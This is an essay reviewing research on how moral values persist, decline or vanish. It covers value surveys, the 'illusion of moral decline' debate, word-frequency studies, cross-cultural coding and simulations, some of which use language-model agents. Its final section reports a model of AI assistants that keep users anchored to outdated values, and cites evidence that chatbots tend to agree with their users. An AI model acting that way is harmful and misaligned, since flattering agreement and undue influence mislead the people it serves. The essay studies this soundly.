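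The eighth round of the survey runs from January 2024 to 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. Some national results are already out, and the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis reports that Greeks have become more interested in politics since the previous round. The World Values Survey's *WVS Webinar on April 08. Trust in a Changing World* (2026) summarises research that draws on the survey and on regional polls. This research finds that trust in institutions has fallen sharply worldwide, while trust between people has risen in some places and fallen in others. People who distrust their government because they think it lies to them, and who resent this, are still judging it by the value of honesty, so a fall in trust does not show that people value honesty less.

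The European Values Study, a related project, is also carrying out a new round. Its outline, *Survey 2026*, combines the older question of which values Europeans hold with a newer interest in "European Values", those written into the European Union's treaty. This could help to separate adherence from standing, because the treaty gives those values official standing whatever citizens think of them.

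### The same people, years apart

National averages can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions, so some researchers survey the same people repeatedly. The psychologists Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley did this with New Zealand adults over three years. People who cared more than others about a value at the start mostly still did at the end.

The pandemic was a harder test of whether values persist. Ella Daniel and colleagues had been following Australian adults since 2017 and questioned them again in 2020. The participants gave more importance to security, conformity and tradition than before, and less to independence and excitement. Schwartz's theory predicts the greater concern with security. But the researchers used his fixed list of values, so they could see independence become less important to people but could hardly have seen it disappear.

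*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* cites a meta-analysis of 492,298 people in 239 samples, which found that older people are slightly more concerned about every kind of moral consideration in moral foundations theory. The average correlation with age was 0.06, so age accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences between people. The correlation for loyalty was only 0.04, smaller than one would expect if each generation had cared much less about loyalty than the last. However, a sample from New Zealand had a much larger average correlation of 0.21, and its age differences were greater for loyalty, authority and purity than for harm and fairness. Neither result can separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

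### The belief that people are getting worse

Most people say in surveys that morality is declining. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said it had declined. The share who said so was no higher in recent polls than in old ones. In 59 other countries, majorities reported decline on 86 per cent of 58 similar questions.

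The two psychologists also ran their own studies, in which Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one study the average rating was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Participants in another study attributed the decline they perceived both to individuals getting worse as they grew older and to worse people replacing better ones.

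To check whether participants were right, Mastroianni and Gilbert analysed 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. Pollsters had asked, for example, whether respondents had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, whether anyone had assaulted or mugged them, and whether people had treated them with respect the day before. Between 1965 and 2020, 4.5 million Americans answered these questions, and the year of the survey explained on average less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. For a further 7.4 million answers from other countries, the figure was below 0.2 per cent. Laboratory evidence also counts against a decline. People became more cooperative in experiments run between 1956 and 2017 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other.

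Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two ordinary biases produce the illusion. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. If so, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, or times before they were born. Participants did think that their own acquaintances had improved, and they saw no decline before their birth. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated the study about earlier times with 533 people and found the same pattern. This confirms what people believe about the past but does not show that they are mistaken.

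Critics have mostly attacked the claim that nothing has changed. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that most of the questions about actual conduct cover only about 2000 to 2015. One of the very few that go back to the 1970s or earlier asks whether most people can be trusted. The share of Americans who say yes fell from about 45 to about 30 per cent in fifty years, yet this counts as negligible by Mastroianni and Gilbert's measure.

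Alexander was unsure of the statistics, but his suspicion was sound, as a short calculation shows. Yes-or-no answers vary a great deal within any one year. If 37.5 per cent of people say yes, the variance of their answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. A share that falls evenly by 15 percentage points has a variance over the period of 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

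0.0019 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.008,

so the year explains only 0.8 per cent of the variation although trust has fallen by a third. By the same reasoning, 0.3 per cent is compatible with a change of about nine points. The surveys are therefore good evidence against a collapse in everyday decency, but they can't rule out a moderate decline.

Alexander's other objection matters more for the loss of values. Among the roughly one hundred questions about conduct, he found none about sex, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work or respect for elders. An American born in 1940 might have learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage, and by that standard morality has declined a lot. Alexander suggests that each generation notices, correctly, that others no longer live up to the morality it learned as children. The Roman historian Livy, whom Mastroianni and Gilbert quote complaining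 of moral decline two thousand years ago, valued ancestral rites and deference to patricians, and both did later lose their standing.

When Mastroianni and Gilbert collected questions about perceived decline, they excluded topics whose moral relevance had changed considerably over time, such as men holding doors for women. This is a sensible way to study kindness and honesty, but it leaves out the values most likely to have disappeared.

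Alexander's explanation works best for the old polls, many of which asked only about "moral values". It is less convincing for the studies that asked about kindness and honesty, because people reported a decline in those too, and nothing suggests that their parents meant something very different by "kind". He also noted that participants gave slightly lower ratings to people living forty years before the participants were born than to people living twenty years before, which would fit the idea that everyone judges by the standards of their own childhood. The replication found a difference in the same direction but reported the two ratings as equivalent because the difference was so small.

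The conduct questions come closest to testing loss of adherence, one of the four kinds of loss, though people can behave kindly without caring much about kindness. The complaints are evidence about standing, because someone who says that people are less honest than they used to be still expects honesty and thinks its absence needs explaining. If people believed for long enough that nobody else cared about honesty, they might stop expecting it, much as pluralistic ignorance can keep an unpopular norm alive. But Americans have believed in moral decline for at least seventy years, and most still seem to expect honesty from one another.

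### Counting moral words

Few polls predate the Second World War, so researchers who want to study earlier periods count words in books. They mostly use Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned volumes, and calculate what share of all the words printed each year a given word makes up.

Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, tracked how often moral words appeared in American books of the twentieth century. General terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" became rarer, as did 74 per cent of fifty words for particular virtues, such as "honesty" and "kindness". The researchers were at first cautious, saying in an interview quoted in Motherboard's *America's Books Are Less Moral, but Is America?* (2012) that it would be a stretch to infer that Americans had become less moral. They did think the vocabulary for discussing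 right and wrong was shrinking.

In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) measured how often 304 words and word stems appeared in English-language books from any country. They divided the words into one general set and five sets from moral foundations theory. They expressed each word's frequency in each year as a percentage of its highest yearly frequency, then averaged these percentages within each set.

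| Vocabulary | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Morality in general ("good", "evil", "principle") | Fell steeply until about 1980, then rose steeply |
| Purity | Fell and rose in almost the same way |
| Harm | Fell gently until about 1960, then rose steeply from about 1980 |
| Loyalty to a group | Rose steadily |
| Authority | Fell until about 1950, rose to a peak in the late 1960s, then fell sharply |
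| Fairness | No consistent pattern |

The recovery after 1980 counts strongly against reading the earlier fall as a sign that moral values were dying out. The table also gives little support to the idea that concern for individuals has replaced concern for the group, since words about loyalty rose throughout the century. The fairness words are not good evidence for or against either idea, because *Twentieth century morality* reports that in a random split of these words into two halves, one half tended to fall when the other rose.

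Prinzing, a researcher at Wake Forest University, counted the Kesebirs' fifty virtue words in American books from 1800 to 2022. Their use fell sharply during the nineteenth century and levelled off around 1920. It has risen since the 1990s and is now higher than at any time since about the American Civil War. He found no significant change between 1900 and 1999, the period in which the Kesebirs had found a decline.

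Both results can be true of the same words. The Kesebirs counted how many words became rarer, so "humbleness" mattered as much as "love". Prinzing averaged the changes in frequency, so common words could affect the result more, because their frequencies can change by far larger amounts. Suppose three rare words each fall from two uses per million to one, while a common word rises from 100 to 103. Three-quarters of the words have declined, but the combined frequency of all four is unchanged. The Kesebirs' method is better for noticing that a particular virtue has disappeared from books, and Prinzing's is better for judging how much people write about virtue overall.

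### Why a rarer word need not mean a lost value

People write about what is new, disputed or in danger, so a word may become common when the value behind it is under threat. The peak in authority words in the late 1960s came largely from words such as "defy", "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel", so it does not show that respect for authority was at its height. Conversely, the villagers who never discuss honesty because nobody steals would leave few books about it.

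The collection of books has changed as well. Most of the volumes come from university libraries, and some researchers think that the share of scientific writing has grown. A chemistry textbook seldom mentions decency, so adding more of them makes "decency" a smaller share of the words in the collection, even if novelists and preachers use it as often as ever. Wheeler and colleagues reply that some moral vocabularies grew in spite of this. That is a fair defence of the increases, but the growth of scientific writing may still explain part of the decline in other moral words.

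Words also change their meanings. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, object that earlier counts treated meanings as fixed. "Discrimination" once meant telling things apart, such as one fruit from another, and only later came to mean treating people unjustly. To trace such changes, they used a program that represents each word's meaning in each decade as a point in space, placed so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They then measured a word's distance *m* from the average of 1,930 modern moral words and its distance *n* from the average of 1,200 neutral ones. Its moral relevance in that decade is

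e^(−*m*) / (e^(−*m*) + e^(−*n*)),

which is 0.5 when the two distances are equal and rises as the word moves closer to the moral ones. Across more than 800 words, they found that words tended to acquire moral meanings by moving from concrete uses to abstract ones.

This method could in principle detect a change that frequency counts miss. If "chaste" stayed equally common but drifted towards words about restraint in architecture and prose, its score would fall. But the score would not show whether readers understood the older idea.

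All the word lists are poor tools for finding lost values because they are likely to omit the words for them. Modern researchers compiled the moral foundations dictionary from moral words that came to mind, which were unlikely to include words for forgotten virtues. Ramezani and colleagues started from a better source, the Historical Thesaurus of English, which gave them around 6,000 words about morality, some dating back to Old English. But they removed duplicates and archaic words, the latter because they were beyond the scope of the study, which left 1,722 words. The archaic words they removed might be a good place to start looking for values that English speakers have lost. Many would be old names for things we still value, but a few might have no modern equivalent.

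### Tracing values that nobody names

People often write about a value without using its name. A report on a coal plant may discuss emissions, dwindling reserves and the world our grandchildren will live in without mentioning sustainability. In a 2022 article on energy technologies, de Wildt, van de Poel and Emile Chappin proposed finding such passages with topic models, programs that sort large collections of texts by which words tend to occur together.

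The researcher gives the program a few words closely associated with a value, and the program finds other words that often appear with them. It then estimates how strongly each text involves the resulting topic. The texts can be scientific articles, newspapers or policy documents. By comparing texts from different years, the researcher can see when engineers or journalists began to write about sustainability in connection with a given technology, possibly before they had settled on a word for it.

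De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin applied the method to five kinds of change: a new value emerges, an existing value becomes relevant to a technology, a value's priority shifts, people understand a value differently, or they translate it into different design requirements. Disappearance is not among the five, although researchers could in principle use the method to look for it. If safety vanished from writing about a technology, engineers might have stopped caring about it, or the technology might have become so safe that nobody needed to discuss it. On the pragmatist account, engineers who no longer need to discuss safety will eventually stop caring about it. A researcher could test this by checking whether engineers who had long been silent about safety were slower to respond when a new danger appeared.

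### Morals found almost everywhere

The evidence for persistence comes mainly from comparing societies. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. He uses the mathematics of cooperation to derive seven kinds of moral value, which concern family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. If he is right, every society should approve of all seven, because every society has to solve these problems.

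Curry and colleagues tested this on descriptions of 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' reports. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and found 962 cases where a paragraph showed whether people thought one of the seven kinds of behaviour was good or bad. People thought the behaviour was good in 961 of these cases. In the exception, people admired open theft as a display of dominance.

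In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven values, counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs, and used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out which word counts were evidence that a value was present. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

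| Value | 60 societies, by hand | The same 60, by computer | All 256, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Heroism | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer identified values too often. Of the 579 times it found family values in a paragraph, the human coders had agreed only 110 times. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that because the word counts are similar in the original 60 societies and the rest, the true percentages are probably similar too. That is plausible, but it means most of what we know about the 256 societies still depends on the 60 that people coded by hand.

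In that smaller sample, fairness turned up in only nine societies. This probably doesn't mean that the other 51 had no idea of fairness, because anthropologists may not have written about it. The result of 961 out of 962 is more impressive, and it supports a narrower claim than universality, that people whose judgments of these kinds of cooperation are on record nearly always approve of them.

The word counts also offer a crude test of Morris's theory about attitudes to hierarchy. Words about deference made up 0.18 per cent of the text for hunter-gatherers, 0.21 per cent for intensive farmers and 0.34 per cent for commercial economies. Morris would have expected the highest share among farmers. The test is crude because a passage in which people mock a chief may contain as many words about deference as one in which they obey him. The differences between ways of life were also small for all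 seven values.

Anthropologists mostly describe what people publicly praise and blame, so these studies are evidence about a value's standing. They compare societies but don't follow any one society through time. A value that a society dropped before the first anthropologist arrived would not appear in the archive. But if foragers, herders and city-dwellers all praise bravery, it has presumably survived many changes in how people live.

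However, the seven categories are so broad that a society could lose a specific value without any change in its score. The !Kung of southern Africa, according to an anthropologist whom Alfano and colleagues quote, have no ideal of honour and attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. The original coders counted only bravery as heroism, but the later study also counts generosity, so a society with no warrior virtues can still score on heroism by admiring someone who shares food. If the !Kung had once honoured warriors and stopped, the later method might easily have missed the change.

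Chastity has no clear place among the seven. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust, which moral foundations theory connects with purity. Alfano and colleagues treat honour as a combination of two of the seven, reciprocity and heroism. They cite the Pashtun of Afghanistan and Pakistan, among whom a man may defend his honour by killing someone who has seriously insulted him. No gentleman has fought a duel in Britain for well over a century, but on this scheme both ingredients of the duellist's honour are still present there, since people return favours and give medals for bravery.

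## How far simulations can explain value change

Surveys and old books can show that people stopped honouring a value, but they seldom show why. A simulation can test whether a suggested cause would be enough to produce the change. Most simulations that include values cannot do this, because their builders used values to explain other things rather than to study why values change.

### Values as causes and values as results

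In *Schwartz human values and the economic performance* (2024), Czupryna and colleagues model how the mix of Schwartz's ten values in a community affects its economic output. In communities that give more weight to power, achievement and hedonism, or to security, tradition and conformity, people work longer in the public sector and less in the private sector. The other four values have the opposite effect. Because values are an input, the model might show what a community with little regard for tradition would produce, but not how it came to have so little.

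De Wildt and van de Poel's simulation, published in the same special section, models value change itself. The results of each run include the rise and fall of the society's values.

Some models fall in between. Melnyk and colleagues describe one in which Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues simulated changes in values and changes in institutions during the COVID-19 pandemic as separate processes, then asked how far the changes in values had driven the changes in institutions. In another, Shults and colleagues added values to an existing pandemic model and measured the effect of switching them on or off. Switching a value off can show how people would behave without it, but it is a poor model of how a society loses a value, because the programmer removes it rather than anything in the society.

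### Four ways to represent a value

Even a model of value change may be built so that no value can disappear. Suppose hotels open in a mountain district where villagers take in travellers. The villagers gradually stop doing so and stop expecting it of one another, and after a few generations nobody there thinks that people owe strangers hospitality. A model built this way could not represent that change.

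Schwartz's list of ten values has no separate entry for hospitality, so a modeller who uses it would probably count hospitality under benevolence or tradition. Adding it as an eleventh value wouldn't help much if the program only ranks values, because hospitality could fall to last place but never leave the list.

Other models represent a person's values as a point or direction in a continuous space. Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues (2013), in *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society*, give each person five numbers, one for each foundation in moral foundations theory. They scale the numbers so that their squares add up to 1, so only the balance between them matters. If hospitality were one of five equally strong values, each would have a strength of about 0.45. If hospitality then fell to zero, the other four, if still equal, would have to rise to 0.5. The villagers could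 give up hospitality only by caring more about other values. Vicente and colleagues use this scaling for simplicity, and note that it also keeps differences in values from counting as moral superiority or shallowness. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it means the model cannot represent the loss of all five values or a general decline in morality.

Without the scaling, a villager's position on a hospitality axis might range from −1 to 1, where zero is only the midpoint. Villagers can move to zero, or past it to hostility, but everyone still has a position on the axis.

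A model can allow for loss by giving each value a strength and treating zero as absence. If hospitality falls to zero among simulated villagers, the program still has a variable for it, so they can recover it as soon as some rule raises its strength. They can also acquire only values for which the modeller has included a variable. De Wildt and van de Poel's simulation is closest to this type, since each value that a society creates corresponds to a kind of moral problem already in the program.

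In the most flexible type, the program stores an open list of values, with rules for adding and deleting entries. The villagers can delete hospitality and later add something new, such as a guest's right to be left alone. The rule for adding entries is hard to write. If it makes up random labels, the simulation explains nothing. If it picks from a list prepared in advance, the simulation belongs to the previous type. The modeller also has to decide what counts as the same value, for example whether hospitality has returned or a new value has arisen when the villagers' descendants take in refugees. Historians have the same difficulty with honour and dignity.

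| Representation | Hospitality after the hotels open | Whether a new value can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked fixed list | In last place at worst | No |
| Position in a continuous space | Elsewhere on the same axis | No, only new mixtures |
| Strength that can reach zero | Gone, but with a place kept for it | Only if the modeller provided for it |
| Open list | Deleted | Yes, if a rule produces it |

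The first two representations do not allow a value to disappear, so finding no loss in a simulation that uses either one is not evidence that values are permanent. Values can disappear in the other two, but the results are informative only if the rules for losing a value are realistic.

### When a model reproduces a pattern

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a change in values, but not that it caused the change, because different mechanisms can produce the same result. Suppose records show that the share of villagers who thought they owed strangers a bed fell steadily from 80 to 20 per cent over sixty years. A program in which people forget an unused value could reproduce this decline. So could one in which adults never change their minds but the young don't learn the value, or one in which arguments gradually persuade people that strangers should pay for their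 beds.

The three explanations differ in what else they imply. If the villagers forgot the value together, people of all ages should have changed at about the same time. If the young failed to learn it, the oldest villagers should still have been opening their doors near the end. If arguments changed people's minds, some record of the arguments may survive. Comparing rival models is therefore most useful when it includes evidence that none of them was built to match.

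Melnyk and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, in which one theory explains an observed pattern and another doesn't. They also suggest building several models of the same theory. This would help with the pragmatist account, since de Wildt and van de Poel had to devise their own rule for forgetting. If a fairly short memory brought most of the benefit in models with quite different forgetting rules, it would be more reasonable to credit that result to the theory.

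Sensitivity tests vary a model's settings to see which ones affect the results. In the master's thesis *Exploring Value Change in Sustainable Energy Systems*, Fardeen (2021) ran such tests on a simulated local electricity network shared by restaurants, surf clubs, businesses and industries. The customers care about values such as reliability and affordability, and a value becomes more important to them when the network serves it badly. For instance, when businesses and industries use more power, reliability becomes more important to the surf clubs. Fardeen used feature scoring, which ranks uncertain settings by their influence on the results, and repeated it under policies such as higher capacity and dynamic pricing.

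Such a test can show that a conclusion depends on a number nobody has measured. It can't show that the model's rules are right, because it varies only the settings. Fardeen's model also shows why modellers need to say what an importance of zero means. The thesis describes separate searches for conditions in which a value's importance is above zero and below zero, so zero can hardly mean that the value has disappeared.

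Comparing a simulation with data is a harder test, though how hard depends on the data. Vicente and colleagues compared their model with questionnaires from 14,250 people. Their simulated people adjust their moral views to reduce disagreement with those around them. Some learn mainly from people who disagree with them, while others learn almost as much from people who agree. In the model, groups that learn almost as much from agreement end up with less varied opinions. The researchers infer from psychological studies that conservatives learn more from agreement. If they do, conservatives' answers to the questionnaires fit this pattern.

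To make the comparison, Vicente and colleagues needed a direction in the space to represent the average issue under debate. They couldn't measure this direction, so they used the average moral outlook of conservative respondents. Measuring everyone's distance from the conservative average may itself make conservatives look more alike. The data also show how opinions differ between groups but not how they change over time. The model holds the set of issues fixed, on the assumption that it changes much more slowly than people's opinions.

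Researchers testing a model of value loss would need a series of cases in which the same problem disappeared at different times. For example, the contraceptive pill reached different countries in different years. A modeller could use the first few countries to estimate how quickly people give up a value once the problem it addressed has gone, then predict what happened in the rest. A single rate that fitted all the countries would support the mechanism, whereas fitting a separate rate to each would only redescribe what happened there.

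### Communities of language models

In some recent simulations, each agent is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing to produce text. The researcher describes an agent's values in words, and the agent writes what it will do. In principle, this could free simulations from a fixed list of values, since words can describe any value, but so far researchers have mostly used language models with short lists.

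In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents, all running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, in a simulated community called CIVA. Each agent had to consume about one unit of resources a day or die. Agents could work at one of three factories, explore, send messages, give resources away or attack one another. The researchers used written instructions to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's values in the agents, and checked the effect with questionnaires, including one that Schwartz helped to design for people.

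Communities soon collapsed when the researchers steered them away from benevolence or security. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference. Steering agents away from tradition produced a brief boom and made the community less prone to collapse.

De Wildt and van de Poel could not test the suggestion that societies without stable values may not persist. These results bear on it because simulated societies can die out in CIVA, and some did when benevolence was missing. But societies did better without tradition, so the results don't support a general rule that losing a value endangers a society.

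The results also depend on scarcity. Under the paper's production formula, 25 agents spread evenly over the factories would make about 17 units a day but need about 25, so some will eventually die unless they reorganise their work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed a stress test, and that it makes cooperative values more necessary than they would be in a richer society. They also note that written instructions have only a temporary effect and may change several values at once. An agent instructed to be less benevolent presumably still understands benevolence, so it is more like a cynic than someone who has never heard of it.

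### Moral types that die out

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a value can disappear only when everyone who holds it dies. The simulation begins with eight hunter-gatherers, two of each moral type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about relatives. Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. They gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Children always inherit their parents' type and nobody can learn another, so a type can die out but no new one can arise.

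The agents mostly behaved as the researchers intended. Another language model correctly guessed an agent's type from its behaviour 89 per cent of the time. Each agent also checked its plans against its assigned type before acting, so its values had little opportunity to change.

The table shows how many runs each type survived.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
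| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main cause of survival. Selfish agents did worst overall, but partly because of how the researchers defined them. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, and selfish parents never look after their children. Such agents would struggle even if refusing to cooperate with other adults did them no harm.

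The differences between settings are harder to interpret because there were so few runs. When agents couldn't see one another's types, universal agents survived all four times. The researchers suggest that unconditional helpers do better there because they never need to judge whom to trust. That is plausible, but a type with a 50% chance of surviving each run would survive all four about one time in sixteen.

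### Values that agents never held

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, checked whether agents express their assigned values in conversation. They built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, with details such as age, country, religion and job. They also used each respondent's answers to place the persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values. Pairs of personas from different cultures then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Each persona took part in about six conversations and kept a summary of earlier ones. A separate language model judged which values the personas had expressed.

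| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start | Drifted later | Expressed its values without personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 2% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45% | 4% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32% | 6% | 39% |

These figures use the stricter of the study's two standards, under which an agent fails if its values seem balanced when they should lean one way. The last column comes from a smaller test with 82 personas, which the researchers described only by their values, without details such as country or religion.

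Most agents began with values that didn't match their assigned ones and kept those initial values, so the low drift doesn't mean that the assigned values persisted. The study may also understate drift, because it compares an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two.

Personal details seem to have made failure more likely, at least for the two larger models. Perhaps when a prompt describes an elderly farmer from a particular country, the model's output depends more on general assumptions about such people and less on the values assigned to this one. Telling an agent to be persuasive also multiplied the odds of failure by three to five.

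The errors changed the make-up of the simulated society. About 10 per cent of personas were assigned both traditional and survival values, but after the conversations the judge put between 18 and 39 per cent in that group, depending on the model. The share with balanced positions on both dimensions fell from 20 per cent to between 7 and 13 per cent. A researcher who had not checked the agents at the start could easily have reported that discussion makes people more traditional and more concerned with security.

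Some of this may be due to the test. Anyone discussing unemployment benefits or farm prices is likely to talk about security, whatever else they value. The traditional dimension draws on survey questions such as how important God is in a person's life, which may never come up in a conversation about retail jobs. Atif and colleagues compared the style of the conversations with that of real ones, but did not check whether the judge could recover real people's survey values from what they said on such topics. Still, GPT-4o did far better without the personal details, so the choice of topics can't explain all of its failures.

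### Societies or training data

A result from language-model agents might reflect how people behave in groups, or only what the models learned in training. One check is to repeat the simulation with a different model. Zhou and colleagues repeated their plentiful-food setting with two other models, and the kin-focused type again prevailed in most runs. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but all three models probably learned from much of the same writing, including a great deal about the evolution of cooperation. An agent told to be a hunter-gatherer who cares for kin may act like those described in that writing. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups of people. Atif and colleagues' three models, for example, all moved personas towards survival values that the original respondents did not hold.

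Training data also limits which kinds of value loss a simulation can reproduce. To simulate loss of adherence or standing, a researcher could tell a community of agents that nobody cares about chastity any more, and observe whether they still reproach one another for breaches of it. But the model behind the agents was trained on centuries of writing about chastity and can explain what St Jerome meant by it. To simulate loss of concept, the researcher would need a model trained on texts that lacked the idea.

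### Values alongside AI assistants

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind use equations to model what would happen to people's values if everyone had a personal AI assistant that learned those values and acted on them. They represent a person's values as a point *V* in a continuous space, usually with 60 dimensions. A second point, *M*, represents the assistant's estimate of those values. A third, *E*, which the paper calls the environment, represents the values that would best suit present circumstances.

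Four forces change a person's values at each step. There is a small random change, a pull towards the average *A* of the person's acquaintances, a pull towards the assistant's picture and a pull towards the environment, as people learn from experience what works:

Δ*V* = random change + *s*(*A* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*).

The assistant meanwhile updates its picture at a rate *λ*:

Δ*M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*).

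Because the assistant learns from the past, its picture of what people value is always somewhat out of date, and it pulls them back towards their earlier values. In the equations, *α* measures how much the assistant influences its user. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", though they admit the term is unusual.

Their main result concerns one person and one assistant in an environment that moves at a steady speed *v*. After a while all three points move at that speed, one behind another. The assistant must be *v*/*λ* behind the person, since that is the distance at which its updates keep pace. It therefore pulls the person back with a force of *αv*/*λ*. The environment has to overcome this pull and still move the person forward at speed *v*, so the distance between the person and the environment must be

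*v*/*w* + *αv*/(*λw*).

The first term is how far behind people would be without the assistant's influence, and the second is how much further behind the assistant puts them. At the paper's default settings (*w* = 0.05, and *α* and *λ* both 0.1), each term is 20 steps, so people are 40 steps behind instead of 20. The assistant is 50 steps behind.

The distance between the person and the assistant does not depend on *α*, the assistant's influence. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so they have no reason to use a more influential assistant less, even though it leaves them further behind the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They prove that, under their assumptions, more influence always worsens the combined fit of person and assistant to the environment.

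The proof establishes the direction of the effect, but the effect may be small. In the model, utility measures how well the pair's values suit circumstances. At the default speed of 0.002 per step, the assistant's influence lowers the pair's utility from about 99 to 98 per cent of its maximum. The loss would be larger if circumstances changed faster or the assistant learned more slowly.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden shocks, and describe people with strongly influential assistants as trapped in outdated values, but their equations imply only a delay. If the environment stays still after a shock, the assistant gradually catches up with its user and both eventually reach the new position. The user would be held back permanently only if the assistant never updated its picture of them. In one experiment the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. With an *α* of 0.5 and the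 default settings for the other forces, a person would by then still have more than a third of the distance to cover, compared with about 6 per cent for an *α* of 0.1. This delay is not lock-in in MacAskill's sense, which means that people are very unlikely ever to adopt other values.

Slowness may matter more if circumstances depend on what people value. In one extension of the model, institutions adjust to public opinion, so people who are slow to change also slow down their institutions. If institutions follow opinion as readily as people adapt to circumstances, change proceeds at half the speed that outside events would otherwise cause, or a third with assistants at the default settings.

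The model's axes are permanent, so no value can vanish from it, but a group's distinctive outlook can disappear. Suppose a position of 1 on some axis suits one group's circumstances and −1 suits another's. If social influence is strong enough, everyone ends up near 0, which suits neither group. Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse. In the basic model, the assistants don't contribute to it, because they stop influencing their users once they have caught up with their users' positions.

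The paper does not estimate any of these forces from data on real people. It cites experiments in which AI changed people's views, including one by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for at least two months. These experiments show that AI can influence people, but the assistant in the model has the opposite effect, keeping people at the views they already had. The paper also cites evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is closer to the effect the model assumes.

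Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster when its user falls behind. To do this, the assistant would need to know which values suited the new circumstances, and they accept that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signs. They also acknowledge that, in the model, people should follow every change in the environment. If a country began to abandon equal rights, a citizen who still believed in them would count as maladapted, and an assistant that helped her keep that belief would count as harming her.
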